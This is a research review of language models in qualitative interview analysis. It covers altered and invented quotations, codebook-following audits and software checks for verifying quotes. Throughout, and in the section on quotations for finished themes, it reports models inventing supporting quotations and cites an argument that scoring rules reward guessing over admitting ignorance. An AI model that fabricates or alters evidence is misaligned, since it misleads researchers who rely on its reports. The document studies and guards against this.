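| Possible cause | Likely error | Tested on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Little training in exact copying | Paraphrase | Yes, including on synthetic interviews |
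| Similar wording in several places | Drift from one passage to another | Yes, on artificial strings |
| No request for exact words | Paraphrase | No, the available comparison also changes the material |
| Hesitant speech | Unmarked cuts and smoothing | No |
| Very long input | Invention, or quotations only from the opening pages | Not with interviews |
| Several tasks in one prompt | Invention, ignored instructions | No |
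| A quotation requested for a finished theme | Invention, or a genuine quotation that proves too little | Only where the source contained an answer |
| Training that rewards guessing | Invention | No, the argument is theoretical |

### Prompts that never ask for exact words

Jowsey and colleagues asked Copilot for "relevant data excerpts" and told it to "Provide quotes from participants to support each theme." Their prompt did not require the quotations to be exact, though a person might assume that they had to be.

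Models do much better when the prompt explicitly asks for verbatim quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a short verbatim quotation from the guideline to every clinical claim. Eleven models copied between 94.5% and 100% of their quotations correctly. The check allowed small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle.

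GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% on this test, and 94.3% if only character-for-character matches count. In the parent-teacher interviews of Chen and Ou, whose prompt did not ask for exact copies, fewer than half of the same model's quotations were verbatim. The instruction probably explains much of this gap, but the material was also very different, because the guidelines were written in English and the interviews imitated spoken Chinese. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would have to give the model the same interviews with and without the word "verbatim" in the prompt.

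Small models often fail to copy text exactly even when told to. In the clinical test, GLM-4.7-Flash copied 78.8% of its quotations correctly, Claude Haiku 4.5 69.0% and GPT-4.1-mini 66.2%.

Some qualitative researchers already ask the model for exact words. Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, gave GPT-4 Turbo ten paragraphs at a time and asked for each code with "the exact sentence or passage it was derived from". Their analysts considered the codes taken from participants' own words the most reliable part of the output. But the team did not compare this prompt with a looser one, so it is unclear how much the wording helped.

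### Hesitant speech

In line 6 of the invented interview, the patient says "If they had a night line, um, I would ring it." An exact copy has "um" after the first comma, where most written English would go straight to "I", so hesitations are probably among the hardest words for a model to copy.

Models may also have learned from published quotations to leave out filler words and false starts. *RAELM* (2026), an interview study, states in its methods that it removes them from otherwise verbatim quotations. Training data probably contains far more quotations of this kind than raw transcripts. Similarly, redasadki.me's *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a model drafting two research reports altered three quotations, tidying a stray space and smoothing a phrase.

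Models sometimes tidy quotations less than human authors do, though. De Paoli prints two versions of a remark about a course for parents, one from Dunn and colleagues' paper and one extracted by GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept an "ehm" that the published version leaves out, but it dropped the speaker's opening words, "I feel on one hand", and began with a capital letter, as if the sentence had started there. None of these studies gave a model the same interview with and without its hesitations, so their effect remains a plausible guess.

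### Long inputs and crowded prompts

Copilot took most of its quotations from the first two or three pages of each dataset. A chat product may pass only part of a long file to the model, or the model may receive the whole file but make poor use of the later pages. Jowsey and colleagues' results fit both explanations. A model cannot copy a passage that it cannot reach, and if it has to supply a quotation anyway, it will make one up from general patterns of language.

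Experiments on small models show that finding a passage is a skill in its own right. Godey and Artzi trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a component for copying tokens directly from earlier text, then tested whether the models could find a seven-digit number hidden in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. In one pair, whose layers could each access only the nearest 256 tokens, the standard model found the number 14.3% of the time, and the model with the copying component found it 99.4% of the time. When the layers could access the whole text, the component raised the rate only from 49.7% to 54.8%. These models were much smaller than commercial ones and had trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens, so the figures do not predict how a current product would handle a set of interviews.

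Wen and colleagues found that leading models' accuracy at copying strings fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. But the models had to copy the entire input, whereas a researcher usually wants one or two sentences from a long transcript.

Asking for many things at once may add to the problem. Jowsey and colleagues used a single prompt for the whole analysis. It asked for the number of participants behind each theme, but none of the five outputs gave it. Copilot clearly missed some instructions, and a crowded prompt is a likely reason. De Paoli's reanalysis cannot settle this, because it split up the data as well as the tasks and used a different model.

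Other teams have also worked with smaller portions of text. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) coded 15 interviews segment by segment because an earlier study had found that models extracted excerpts inconsistently. In *Performance Evaluation of LLM Hallucination Reduction Strategies for Reliable Qualitative Analysis*, Adeseye, Isoaho and Mohammad (2026) identified 12 types of hallucination and responded by refining prompts, filtering noise and processing in batches. Using smaller portions is sensible and takes little effort, but the size of its effect on quotations is unknown.

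### A quotation for a theme already written

Suppose a model has written the theme "Patients have lost faith in nurses" and needs a quotation to support it. In the transcript, only one patient doubted one nurse. "Nobody at the clinic ever listened to me" fits the theme better than anything that patient said. If the model begins that sentence, its induction heads have no matching passage to copy, so the theme and general patterns of language determine the rest. This could explain inventions like Copilot's line about workforce immigration.

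The clinical test also put the claim before the quotation, and most models still quoted accurately. Instead, they failed by choosing quotations that covered only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a model acting as judge found only 37.1% of the claims fully supported. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but its quotation did not mention when to start. When the researchers changed the prompt to require support for every point, support improved for most models and copying accuracy hardly changed.

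However, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini generate each question from a section of the guidelines, so the source nearly always contained something relevant to quote. So the test cannot show what a model does when a theme has no support in the source, which is when invention seems most likely.

Kalai and colleagues suggest why a model might invent a quotation instead of admitting that it found none. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. If wrong answers were penalized one point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore be teaching them to guess. Asking for quotations under every theme creates a similar situation,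 because a theme without one looks like a failure.

The argument is persuasive, but Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under both scoring rules and compare the results. Many of their examples also concern facts that a model may never have learned, such as a stranger's birthday, whereas a transcript is in the prompt. Their theory does cover errors that contradict the prompt. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. But the pressure to answer does not always produce an invention. Some models in the clinical test left claims without a quotation, and GPT-4.1-mini did this for about half of its claims.

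A researcher could test the idea by running the same prompt with and without the sentence "If no passage supports the theme, write NONE", using some themes that the transcripts do not support. If the model invented fewer quotations with the sentence included, the permission to write NONE would be the cause. The sentence is easy to add in the meantime, although a model might also write NONE when a supporting passage exists but is hard to find.

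### Why a more capable model may still paraphrase

A more capable model helps most when the researcher has asked for exact words. In the clinical test, larger models generally copied more accurately than smaller ones from the same developer. Without that request, a capable model may paraphrase, since a clear restatement can reasonably seem more useful. In Chen and Ou's comparison of four large models, GPT-5.4 reworded many of the parents' remarks, although its plans came closest in meaning to the teachers' versions.

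Training can change this default. Chen and Ou retrained a small model on examples with exact quotations and kept the instruction and decoding method the same, so the large rise in its verbatim rate must have come from the training. This is the clearest evidence for any single cause, although the interviews were synthetic and the sample was small.

Zhang and colleagues' copying tests support this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the three large commercial or open models they tried, gave exactly the right output for only 56% of the tasks that involved copying contract clauses. Three much smaller models scored 6% to 19% before training on similar tasks and 90% to 99% afterward. The contract tasks also required placing the clauses inside JSON, so some of the failures may have come from formatting. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on this kind of task copied more reliably than a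 far more capable model without that training.

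## Why does a model give a passage the wrong code?

To interpret a code, a model can use both the definition in the codebook and what it learned in training about the words in the code's name. Relying on the name could explain why a model gives CONTACT to line 6 of the invented interview, where the patient only imagines a call. The line falls outside the definition but fits the everyday meaning of "contact" fairly well.

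On most passages, a code's name and its definition lead to the same code. Line 3, "I did not trust the nurse to call back", is DISTRUST by both, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, researchers change the codebook so that the name and the definition lead to different codes.

### Tests that separate the definition from the name

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes seven tests of whether a model can use a codebook. The table shows four of them applied to the invented codebook.

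| Test | Change | What a model that follows the codebook does |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | The three names become LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and LABEL_3 | Gives line 3 the label above the definition about doubt |
| Swapped labels | Each name moves to another code's definition | The same, although the name no longer suits the line |
| Reordered entries | CONTACT comes first and DISTRUST last | Gives every line the same code as before |
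| Added exclusion rule | DISTRUST no longer applies if the passage mentions an elephant | Withholds DISTRUST only when the rule and an elephant are both present |

For the swapped-label test, the invented codebook might look like this, with the rules and examples moving along with their definitions:

| Name | Definition now under it |
|---|---|
| DISTRUST | The patient phones the clinic |
| FAMILY HELP | The patient doubts that staff will do what they should |
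| CONTACT | A relative helps with the patient's care |

The correct code for line 3 is now FAMILY HELP. The line has nothing to do with family, so a model is unlikely to assign that code unless it used the definition. If it assigns DISTRUST, it has used the old meaning of that name. If it assigns CONTACT, it may have matched the word "call" to the code's name. Line 4, in which the sister drives the patient to hospital, should now get CONTACT.

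The exclusion test needs four versions of each case, because a model could pass a single version by luck. Halterman and Keith added a note about elephants to the codebook and the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the text, then tried every combination of the original and changed codebook and text. A model passes only if it gets all four right.

A sensible person given a codebook with swapped names might assume the swap was a mistake and correct it without saying so. A model that fails this test may therefore still be able to follow a definition. Its failure shows that a code's name can outweigh the definition when the two conflict.

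### The first results

Halterman and Keith used three sets of texts that people had already coded: news reports of protests in the United States (8 codes), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12 codes) and sentences from party manifestos (142 codes). They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and continued to the later stages with the two they judged most useful, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B.

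With the codebook in the prompt, the best F1 scores were 0.65 on protests, 0.57 on Pakistan and 0.21 on manifestos. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies a code where it doesn't belong or misses one where it does. On the Pakistan reports, both models did poorly on the exclusion test, and their scores fell when the codes had neutral or swapped names.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which ones Mistral-7B relied on. The full codebook gave an F1 of 0.53. Names alone gave 0.29, and adding only the definitions lowered this to 0.20. They also read the model's answers by hand. In one, it had coded support for education funding as welfare, although the welfare entry excluded education. In another, it chose "rally" for a report that contained that word but met the definition of a demonstration.

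Fine-tuning, or further training on examples that people have coded, raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82. The model may have learned to follow the codebook, or it may have learned the human coders' habits.

### Two audits from 2026

Political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom, depends on fine distinctions. Announcing a hunger strike is coded THREATEN, staging it is coded PROTEST, and ending it is coded YIELD. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters sort 1,033 examples into 15 such codes.

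More detailed codebooks helped. The average F1 was 0.457 when the models were given only the names of the codes, 0.574 when they were also given short definitions, and 0.633 with a fuller codebook that added examples, rules for promised and halted actions, and notes on codes that coders often confuse. The fuller codebook helped much less when the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, raising the score from 0.893 to 0.914.

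The researchers then changed the codebook and reran 312 of the examples. Reversing the order of the entries in the fuller version changed 21.2% of the answers, but accuracy hardly moved (0.619 before and 0.625 after) because about as many answers became right as became wrong. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the instability. F1 was 0.519 with neutral labels. With swapped labels it was 0.081, roughly what random guessing among 15 codes would give. In one swapped case, the codebook had the name AID above the definition of a threat, but the model still answered THREATEN for the sentence "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree".

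Reversing the order changed 25.5% of the answers with the short codebook and slightly fewer with the fuller one. With neutral or swapped labels, the fuller codebook gave slightly worse results than the short one.

The swapped-label score probably exaggerates the problem. He and colleagues renamed the codebook's entries but left the old names in the instructions, some definitions and the examples of how to answer, so the prompt contradicted itself. They acknowledge that the test cannot separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of the leftover instructions. They also tried only one rearrangement of the names, gave no margins of error for these tests and did not test the changed codebooks on people.

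*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) is more informative because it records which meaning each answer matched. The audit used Halterman and Keith's three datasets, with the manifesto codes cut to 49. The researchers rearranged the definitions in ten ways and had Mistral-7B code 1,000 texts from each dataset under each arrangement.

| Dataset | Codes | Matched the new definition | Matched the old meaning | Another code | No valid code |
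|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

A model that picked codes at random would match the new definition about 12%, 8% and 2% of the time, so Mistral-7B hardly followed the new definitions. It did not simply keep the old meanings either, since about two thirds of its answers on the Pakistan reports matched neither the old meaning nor the new one. That looks more like confusion than reliance on the codes' names.

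In a smaller test with 200 texts and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, matched the new definition in 24.5% of cases on both protests and Pakistan, but it matched the old meaning about twice as often. On manifestos, it never followed the new definition.

Fine-tuning did not make models follow definitions more reliably. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human-coded texts and repeated the test. Agreement with the old meaning rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the new definition fell for both models on the protest data, did not change reliably in three combinations, and rose by 2 points in one. Scores under the ordinary codebook improved in all six. The large gains that Halterman and Keith found from fine-tuning therefore probably came mostly from learning how the human coders had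 used each name.

Coded examples in the prompt also strongly influenced the codes a model chose. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a new name but left the old codes on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. When they recoded the examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. A researcher who revises a definition halfway through a project should recode the examples in the prompt too.

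They also tested neutral names in a milder version of the test, which swapped only two codes and left the old codes on the examples. The neutral names raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the protest reports from 0.22 to 0.48 but made no difference on the manifestos. So familiar names explain part of the problem, at least where they are everyday words such as "rally".

The audit covers three English political datasets and a few open models. It moves whole definitions from one code's name to another's, so it doesn't show whether a model would apply a small change to one code's boundary, which is what qualitative researchers usually need it to do. Neither 2026 audit tested a leading commercial model.

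### How far a definition can move a model

Other experiments show that models do respond to definitions, to varying degrees. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, swapped definitions on four tasks and scored the results from –1 to 1, where 0 is chance. GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on a general task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, but halved from 0.35 to 0.17 on sorting posts about mental health. They conclude that models rely more on their own understanding in general tasks and benefit more from definitions in specialised ones. When the definitions on the general task were plainly wrong, GPT-4 declined to answer, but none of the three smaller models did so.

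Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models judge whether online comments were toxic, first without a definition and then with definitions, examples or both. The added guidance corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors, and 20.8% of those in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence.

The definitions did affect the models' coding, however. When the researchers supplied a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of comments the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low, and with broad definitions of toxicity it was 9 to 13 points too high. A model seems to start from its own idea of a code and shift only part of the way toward the definition it is given. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so a model's confidence does not show when a definition is wrong.

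A researcher can estimate in advance how far a model's understanding of a concept is from the definition it is supposed to apply. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to code that dataset more accurately.

### Codes that are hard to apply

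A model can give a passage the wrong code when the code depends on something the speaker never says, such as a motive. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) had models code chat messages from economics experiments. One task was to recognise promises, which people usually make openly, and two others were to infer how many steps ahead a player was thinking. With one-line descriptions of the codes, GPT-5.4 got 73% of the promises right but only 47% and 50% on the other two tasks. Giving it the full codebook without the worked examples raised both of those scores to 81%, while the promise score barely changed, at 74%.

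This suggests that a detailed definition helps most when the model has not already learned what the code means. The scores probably overstate the model's performance, though, because the researchers kept only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which excludes many of the hardest ones.

People also struggle to apply such codes. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean coded texts from 14 political science studies without discussing them. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.87 for negative campaigning and –0.02 for emotive rhetoric. When careful readers agree on a code no more than they would by chance, there is no stable standard for a model to match.

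Long codebooks also cause problems. In Halterman and Keith's hand-checked sample of manifesto sentences, 45% of Mistral-7B's answers broke the rules on permitted codes, for example by giving several codes or inventing one. With the 8-code and 12-code codebooks, the rates were 2% and 0%. The manifesto texts are also much shorter than the protest reports, so codebook length may not be the only cause. But *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) also lists codebook complexity among the strongest influences on agreement in earlier studies.

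Asking about one code at a time didn't improve accuracy in Halterman and Keith's preliminary tests, and it prevents the model from comparing similar codes. For example, their codebook has separate codes for assassinations and drone assassinations, and a model given only the first could reasonably apply it to a drone strike.

Missing context causes another kind of error. In line 6 of the invented interview, the patient begins with "Not really", which can't be understood without the interviewer's remark before it. Casanova and colleagues found that the errors models were least confident about came largely from very short texts, with a median of 6 words against 22 elsewhere. Many were single words from game chats, such as "noob" or "bot", whose toxicity depends on the conversation. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* similarly links errors to meaning that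 is implied, or that depends on the structure of a story or on something outside the passage. Splitting transcripts into small segments may help a model quote accurately, but it can remove the context that a code depends on. Including the surrounding lines and telling the model to code only the target segment avoids this.

A model can easily apply a rare code too often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passages deserve a code, and a model finds 18 of them but also wrongly applies the code to 5% of the other 980. That adds 49 false codings, so 73% of the passages given the code don't belong there. Yet the model is right about 95% of all passages. Coded examples also help less with rare codes. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the software chose examples that resembled the text to be coded. At least one example had the correct code for 84% of manifesto sentences overall, but for only 66% of those whose code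 was among the rarest third.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Research teams often share conventions that they never write into the codebook, so a model that follows the written definition will look wrong when its answers are compared with the team's. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* reports many such cases for the coding assistant Muse. When the model seemed to over-code a set of Reddit posts, the human code departed from the written definition 66% of the time. In a second dataset, on sustainability, the figure was 96%. These figures are rough, since the two reviewers who sorted the errors agreed little at first, and Muse's developers had an interest in finding the human coders at fault.

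Sometimes the written definition is missing. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* used a published codebook that listed code names without full definitions, and had to recover the definitions from the original dissertation. Its model then counted 40 or 41 mentions of consent procedures where the codebook listed 28, and 17 to 19 mentions of documentation where it listed 11. The original coder may well have had an unwritten rule about when a mention counts as new.

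In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith point out that human coders would ask about an unclear category, whereas a model can use it without asking. They distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying it. A more accurate model reduces only the second kind.

Clearer rules can help both people and models. For one of their 14 tasks, deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added sharper definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, though familiarity may explain some of the gain because they were coding the same texts a second time. But several recent models, which had no memory of the first round, also reached agreement of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders. Two small models, Mistral-7B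 and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

The wording of a prompt matters less than what the prompt contains, at least for large models. Çelebi and Penczynski changed the layout, paraphrased the text, and added or removed a role such as "behavioral economist". With the full codebook in the prompt, paraphrasing changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the role on its own never made a significant difference. A sentence naming the type of game sometimes helped. With one-line definitions, the same layout change could help the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on one task and hurt it on another.

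Asking the model to reason before answering did not make up for brief definitions. On one of the strategic tasks, reasoning first lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points when the prompt had only one-line definitions, and it made no significant difference when the prompt had the full codebook.

Adding the codebook's 21 worked examples to the full instructions helped much more, raising GPT-5.4's score on promises from 74% to 88%. Researchers with limited time will probably gain more from writing examples than from polishing phrases. Small differences in results between prompts may also be noise, since Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8% to 12% of answers changed when researchers reran an identical prompt.

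### Why high accuracy can hide a failure to follow the codebook

Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64. This is good evidence that models can produce usable codes. But the codes kept their usual names, so the result can't show whether the models relied on the names or the definitions.

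Suppose that patients mention phoning the clinic in 100 of 1,000 interview passages, and that 10 of those calls are imagined. A model that ignores CONTACT's exclusion of imagined calls, but makes no other mistakes, codes 99% of the passages correctly. All ten of its errors are imagined calls coded as CONTACT, so it applies the code to 100 passages instead of 90, which is 11% too many.

The difference matters mainly when researchers define a familiar word in an unusual way. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". One American project counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, but a widely used coding scheme for political events excludes them. A model that relied on its own idea of a protest could produce similar counts under both definitions, and at least one count would be wrong. The same problem arises when a team narrows a definition after reading more interviews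 but keeps the old name.

Overall accuracy will rarely reveal this, because few passages fall near the boundary. A more direct test is to score the model only on passages that the exclusions rule out, such as lines 2 and 6 for CONTACT.

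## How can altered and invented quotations be caught?

A misquotation is easier to catch than a wrong code, because the transcript shows whether someone said the words. Jowsey and colleagues searched for Copilot's quotations one at a time, but a short script can check thousands in seconds. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Save the exact text that the model received, with the document, line number and speaker of every line.
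2. Normalise the quotation and the transcript in the same way, with one form of each character, lower case, single spaces and no punctuation.
3. Search for the whole quotation. If it contains an ellipsis, search for the pieces on either side, in order and within one speaker's turn.
4. If the search fails, find the closest passage, score the similarity and mark the words that differ.
5. Compare the speaker and document of the matching passage with those in the model's record.
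6. Send every quotation that failed step 3 or step 5 to a person, who restores the participant's words or deletes the quotation.
7. Repeat the search on the finished manuscript, and have someone read every printed quotation in its context.

In the invented interview, "I did not trust the nurses to call back" fails step 3, and step 4 finds line 3 and marks "nurses". The phrase "a frightening night" passes step 3 but fails step 5, because the interviewer said it. "I would ring it" passes every automatic step, and only the reader in step 7 will notice the missing condition. Short quotations need extra care in step 5. For example, "night" occurs in lines 4, 5 and 6, one of which is the interviewer's, so the program needs the line number from the model's record to identify the right line.

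### Preparing the text for the search

A search without normalisation raises many false alarms. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guidelines character for character. Another 23.9% matched once the program ignored capitals, curly quotation marks, types of dash, list bullets and the guidelines' reference markers.

Searching the wrong text also raises false alarms. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that a program checked 5,427,588 quotations that a model had taken from descriptions of plants and animals, and found 90.12% of them word for word. Some of the others were genuine but came from a part of the database that the program did not search, and some failed because of the way the database stored quotation marks. An interview team would have the same problem if it corrected its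 transcripts after the model had read them, which is why step 1 matters.

Normalisation can also hide differences in meaning. Without punctuation, "No, more pain" and "No more pain" are identical. Researchers should therefore use the normalised text only for searching, and print the original words from the transcript.

A quotation that matches the transcript exactly may still differ from what the participant said. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, transcribed recordings of 111 people in Scotland with three versions of Whisper, a speech recognition program. Whisper got 8.6% to 10.1% of the words wrong, and mostly removed hesitations. Where the exact words matter, someone should listen to the recording.

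### How a program scores a near match

When the exact search fails, most programs measure how many edits separate the quotation from the closest passage. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of inserted, deleted or substituted characters that turns one text into the other. The words "nurse" and "nurses" are one edit apart, and so are "nurse" and "purse".

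Suppose a model drops "not" from line 3 and returns "I did trust the nurse to call back". The distance is 4 because the model removed three letters and a space, which shortened the quotation from 38 characters to 34. Programs convert this distance into a percentage in different ways.

- Dividing by the longer length gives 1 − 4/38, or 89.5%.
- The `ratio` function in RapidFuzz, a programming library for comparing texts, divides by the two lengths added together. This gives 1 − 4/72, or 94.4%.
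- The `partial_ratio` function looks for the best match anywhere in a longer text, so it suits a search through a whole transcript. It slides a window as long as the quotation along the transcript. The best window of 34 characters shares 30 with the quotation in the right order, and 30/34 is 88.2%.
- The `token_set_ratio` function compares sets of words and gives 100% if one set contains the other. Every word of the altered quotation is in line 3, so it scores 100%.

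A reader who sees "88% match" might assume the quotation has only minor copying errors, even though it states the opposite of what the patient said.

### Why a threshold cannot approve a quotation

Many programs accept any quotation that scores above a threshold. The table shows why this is unsafe, using the `partial_ratio` scores of three altered quotations after normalisation.

| Quotation | Change | Effect on the meaning | Score |
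|---|---|---|---|
| "I did not trust the nurses to call back" | "s" added | Turns doubt about one nurse into doubt about several | 97.4% |
| "If they had a night line, I would ring it" | "um" dropped | None | 92.5% |
| "I did trust the nurse to call back" | "not" dropped | Reverses it | 88.2% |

The harmless change scores between the other two, so no threshold can accept it and reject both of them. Longer quotations are even less safe, because dropping "not" and a space lowers the score by about 4/n, where n is the number of characters left. At a threshold of 80%, the change passes in any quotation longer than 20 characters. At 95%, it still passes in quotations longer than 80 characters, or about 15 words.

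Published systems use very different rules, and some of them would accept the reversed quotation.

| Study | What the program checks | Rule | "I did trust the nurse to call back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loweimi and colleagues | Keywords from speech transcripts | Exact match, or partial ratio above 80 | Accepted, at 88.2 |
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty* | Quotations from research papers | Word alignment above 0.6 | Accepted, at 0.825 or more |
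| *The Order in the Horse's Heart* (2026) | Bible quotations in a study of modern fiction | Search for four-word fragments | Three of five fragments found |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quotations from clinical guidelines | Exact match after normalisation, ellipsis allowed | Rejected |
| Chen and Ou | Parents' remarks to teachers | Exact match after standardising characters and removing spaces | Rejected |

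The rule that Loweimi and colleagues used makes more sense for their own material. They asked three small models to estimate people's anxiety and depression from short recordings and to cite keywords as evidence. In a phrase of a few words, a missing "not" lowers the score much more than in a long quotation. The check found more than 93% of the keywords from Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B in the transcripts, but only 77% to 81% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, because that model often gave clinical labels such as "social withdrawal" instead of the speaker's words.

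The OpenNovelty system assesses whether a research paper's ideas are new. When a model finds that an earlier paper had the same idea, it must quote both papers. A program then compares stretches of each quotation, called anchors, with the source. An anchor counts as found if at least 60% of its words match. The quotation's score is 0.7 times the average share of matching words in the found anchors, plus 0.3 times the share of anchors found. The program halves the score if the anchors lie too far apart in the source.

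An anchor must be at least 20 characters long, so the reversed quotation has room for only one. Six of its eight words, "trust the nurse to call back", match in an unbroken run. The score is therefore 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825, or 1 if the program also counts "I did". Any quotation with a single anchor passes if 60% of its words match, because it scores at least 0.72. "Nobody could trust the nurse to call back" would also score 0.825, although the patient spoke for no one else. A lenient rule is easier to justify for text extracted from PDF files, which often contains broken symbols, than for a clean transcript.

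When a program checks a quotation by its fragments, the result depends on how many must match. Three of the five four-word fragments here occur in line 3, but "I did trust the" and "did trust the nurse" do not. A program that requires only one match will accept the quotation, while one that requires all five will reject it, and the missing fragments show where the problem is.

Even a strict rule can fail if it allows cuts. In the clinical test, the program accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces occurred in the source in the same order. It required at least two pieces of ten or more characters and ignored shorter ones. This rule would reject "I did … trust the nurse to call back", because "I did" is too short. But it would accept "They told me to ring if the wound got worse. I did … trust the nurse to call back", because both pieces are long enough and in the right order. A reader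 can at least see from the dots that something is missing. A program can also display the words that each ellipsis replaced, so the person in step 6 doesn't have to look them up.

The score is still useful for finding the passage a quotation came from and for separating altered quotations from invented ones, but researchers should not use it to decide whether an alteration is acceptable. In *From Transcripts to Themes*, Bakharia, Shibani and colleagues used language models to analyse 20 focus groups on students' use of AI and checked the models' quotations against the transcripts. On average, 8.3% of GPT-4's quotations and 7.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were not verbatim. When the team lowered the matching threshold, they found that many of these were close matches that differed in punctuation or lacked filler words such as "like", and concluded that they were not hallucinations. They were probably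 not invented, but a close match can still be altered in a way that matters, since "like" is not always a filler.

At these rates, checking every quotation that fails the exact search takes little work. If 8.3% of 273 quotations failed, a person would have to compare about 23 with the transcript. The program can put the worst cases first by flagging any change to a negation, a number or a word such as "never" or "would".

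When the wording differs a lot, as between an edited record of a meeting and an automatic transcript, a program may not find the right passage on its own. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) used RapidFuzz to pick out likely passages and then had a model choose among these short excerpts. This raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and cut the cost per correct answer by 87% to 96%. McCammon recommends not using a model for verbatim quotations.

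### Letting the software copy the words

Passage identifiers like Auto-TA's make a safer design possible, in which the model returns only a line number and ordinary software copies the line. For DISTRUST in the invented interview, the model returns 3 and the program prints "I did not trust the nurse to call back." The model cannot drop the word "not" because it never retypes the sentence.

In *Deterministic Quoting*, Yeung builds this into a system that answers questions from documents. Each passage has a unique reference, and a database lookup inserts the text after the last call to the model. The lookup must come last, because a model asked to polish the report afterwards could alter the quotations again.

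Commercial and research systems use variations on this idea. Anthropic's *Citations* feature for developers divides a document into sentences, and Claude cites one or more consecutive sentences. The software extracts the cited text from the document, and Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a valid place in it. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text, which the software does not divide further. If each block is one speaker's turn, a program can look up who spoke the cited words. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, answered medical questions by first marking the relevant sentences in clinical notes. A model then wrote an answer template, and the program filled it with the marked sentences word for word.

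This design can produce long quotations in interview research, because speakers often talk for a hundred words without a clear sentence boundary. A researcher may still have to shorten the passage by hand and mark the cut. But a whole line often includes context that a short quotation leaves out. If the model points to line 6, the quotation includes "Not really" and the condition about the night line as well as "I would ring it".

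The model can also point to the wrong line. A researcher can catch many of these errors by asking the model for both the line number and the words. If the model returns line 4 with the words of line 3, the program will find the mismatch, and it can still print the text from the transcript. This check does not cover what the model writes about the quotation. Willison (2024) recommends Yeung's technique in *7th May 2024* but warns that a model may still choose misleading quotations or make up details in the surrounding text.

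### Keeping a trail from theme to transcript

Some tools for qualitative research keep good records but leave researchers to check the quotations. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* presents a free extension for Google's office programs. A researcher puts one document or segment in each row of a spreadsheet, and the model processes each row separately. The tool writes the answers in neighbouring columns and records the model, prompt, rows and time of each run. Its modules split documents, build prompts, run the model and calculate agreement, but none is designed to check quotations. Because each passage is in the same row as the quotations taken from it, a researcher can add that check with a simple spreadsheet formula.

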